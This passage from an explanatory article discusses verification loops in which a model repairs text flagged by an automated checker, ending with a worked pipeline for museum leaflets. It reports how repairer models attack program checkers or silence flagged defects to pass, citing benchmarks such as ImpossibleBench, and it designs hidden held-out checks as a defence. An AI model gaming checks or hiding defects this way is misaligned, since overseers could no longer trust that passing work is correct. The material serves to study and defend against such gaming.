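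63.1% is still very high, so even a hardened checker shouldn't be the only test of the work, and it's safer to keep its code out of the repairer's reach. Hardening the checker made it reject little honest work, but this may not hold for other tasks, because the researchers selected tasks that the weaker model could solve and for which they had legitimate solutions to replay. On another set of tasks, SETA, the share of honest attempts accepted fell by 4 to 8 points, depending on the model.

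These experiments also concern deliberate attacks on program checkers. Nobody seems to have tested the method on a checker for prose, where most silencing is probably accidental. The obvious way to adapt it is to replace the attacks with silenced passages from an audit, and the legitimate solutions with correct passages that vary in wording.

### Does withholding feedback slow honest repair?

Letting the repairer see the tests helps, at least sometimes. Models in *ImpossibleBench* solved fewer ordinary tasks when they couldn't see the tests. In *SpecBench*, agents built a much better database once the visible tests included combinations of commands. A repairer that doesn't know what failed has to guess, and may change things that were right.

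Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues varied what they showed the model between rounds: nothing, its previous patch, or that patch and a list of failing tests. The type of feedback had no detectable effect on how many issues the models fixed, but the test had only about 11% power, so it would probably have missed a real effect. The result doesn't support the claim that feedback is unnecessary.

A loop needs to withhold very little from the repairer. The repairer can know every requirement and see the full results of the visible checks after every round. Only the cases in the final check have to stay hidden. For example, the *SpecBench* specification included a warning to agents that users would combine the features, but it did not include the hidden tests.

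When a hidden case fails in the final check, the team can show it to the repairer, move it to the visible checks, and write a new hidden case to replace it. The repairer still gets the same information, but one cycle later. This requires a steady supply of new cases, which are easy to write for a database but hard to write for a two-page leaflet. If nobody can write more cases, a person has to read the final version instead.

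### A pipeline for editing documents

Suppose the museum now has 40 leaflets, all written by a language model from the town archive. A pipeline that combines these choices could work as follows:

1. The curator lists what each leaflet has to tell visitors, such as the year a bridge opened and who built it. She sets aside 300 randomly chosen facts as a held-out check and stores the list where the repairer has no access.
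2. She freezes the requirements, the copy of the archive and the checker's version for the whole run.
3. The checker reads each leaflet in a fresh context. Every flag includes the sentence, the requirement and the relevant archive entry.
4. A program groups flags that share a wrong value or source. The curator corrects any common cause, and the model regenerates the affected leaflets.
5. For each remaining flag, the repairer either edits the leaflet, disputes the flag with evidence, or reports that it can't fix the defect.
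6. A fresh checker, which doesn't know that the text is a revision, tests whether the edited leaflet now meets the requirement and still contains every fact that earlier rounds confirmed. If it fails, the pipeline restores the previous version.
7. After two failed attempts, the defect goes to the curator. She also settles the disputes. If the checker was wrong, she has it corrected and tests the new version on passages that it should accept and passages that it should reject.
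8. When no flags are waiting for the repairer, the held-out check runs once over all 40 leaflets and returns only "pass" or "fail". The curator also reads a random sample of passages, as in the audit.
9. If the leaflets fail, she moves the failed facts to the visible check, replaces them with new ones, and starts another cycle. Any silenced defects from her sample become test cases for the checker.

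In the bridge leaflet, the checker flags 1872 and supplies the archive entry for 1827. If the repairer writes "the early 1870s", the edit fails at step 6, because the requirement is to give the year. If the repairer writes 1827, the edit stays, and no later edit may remove the date.

The false alarm about the coast road no longer forces a change either, because the repairer can dispute it by pointing out that the archive entry describes a different bridge. The sentence stays as it is, and the curator has the matching corrected.

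Most of the curator's time goes into the first step and the disputes. For a single leaflet, she would be quicker checking every fact herself. The pipeline also has no automatic check to catch the contradiction between the two paragraphs about why the town wanted the bridge. She will find the contradiction only if one of those paragraphs is in her random sample and she also reads the rest of the leaflet.
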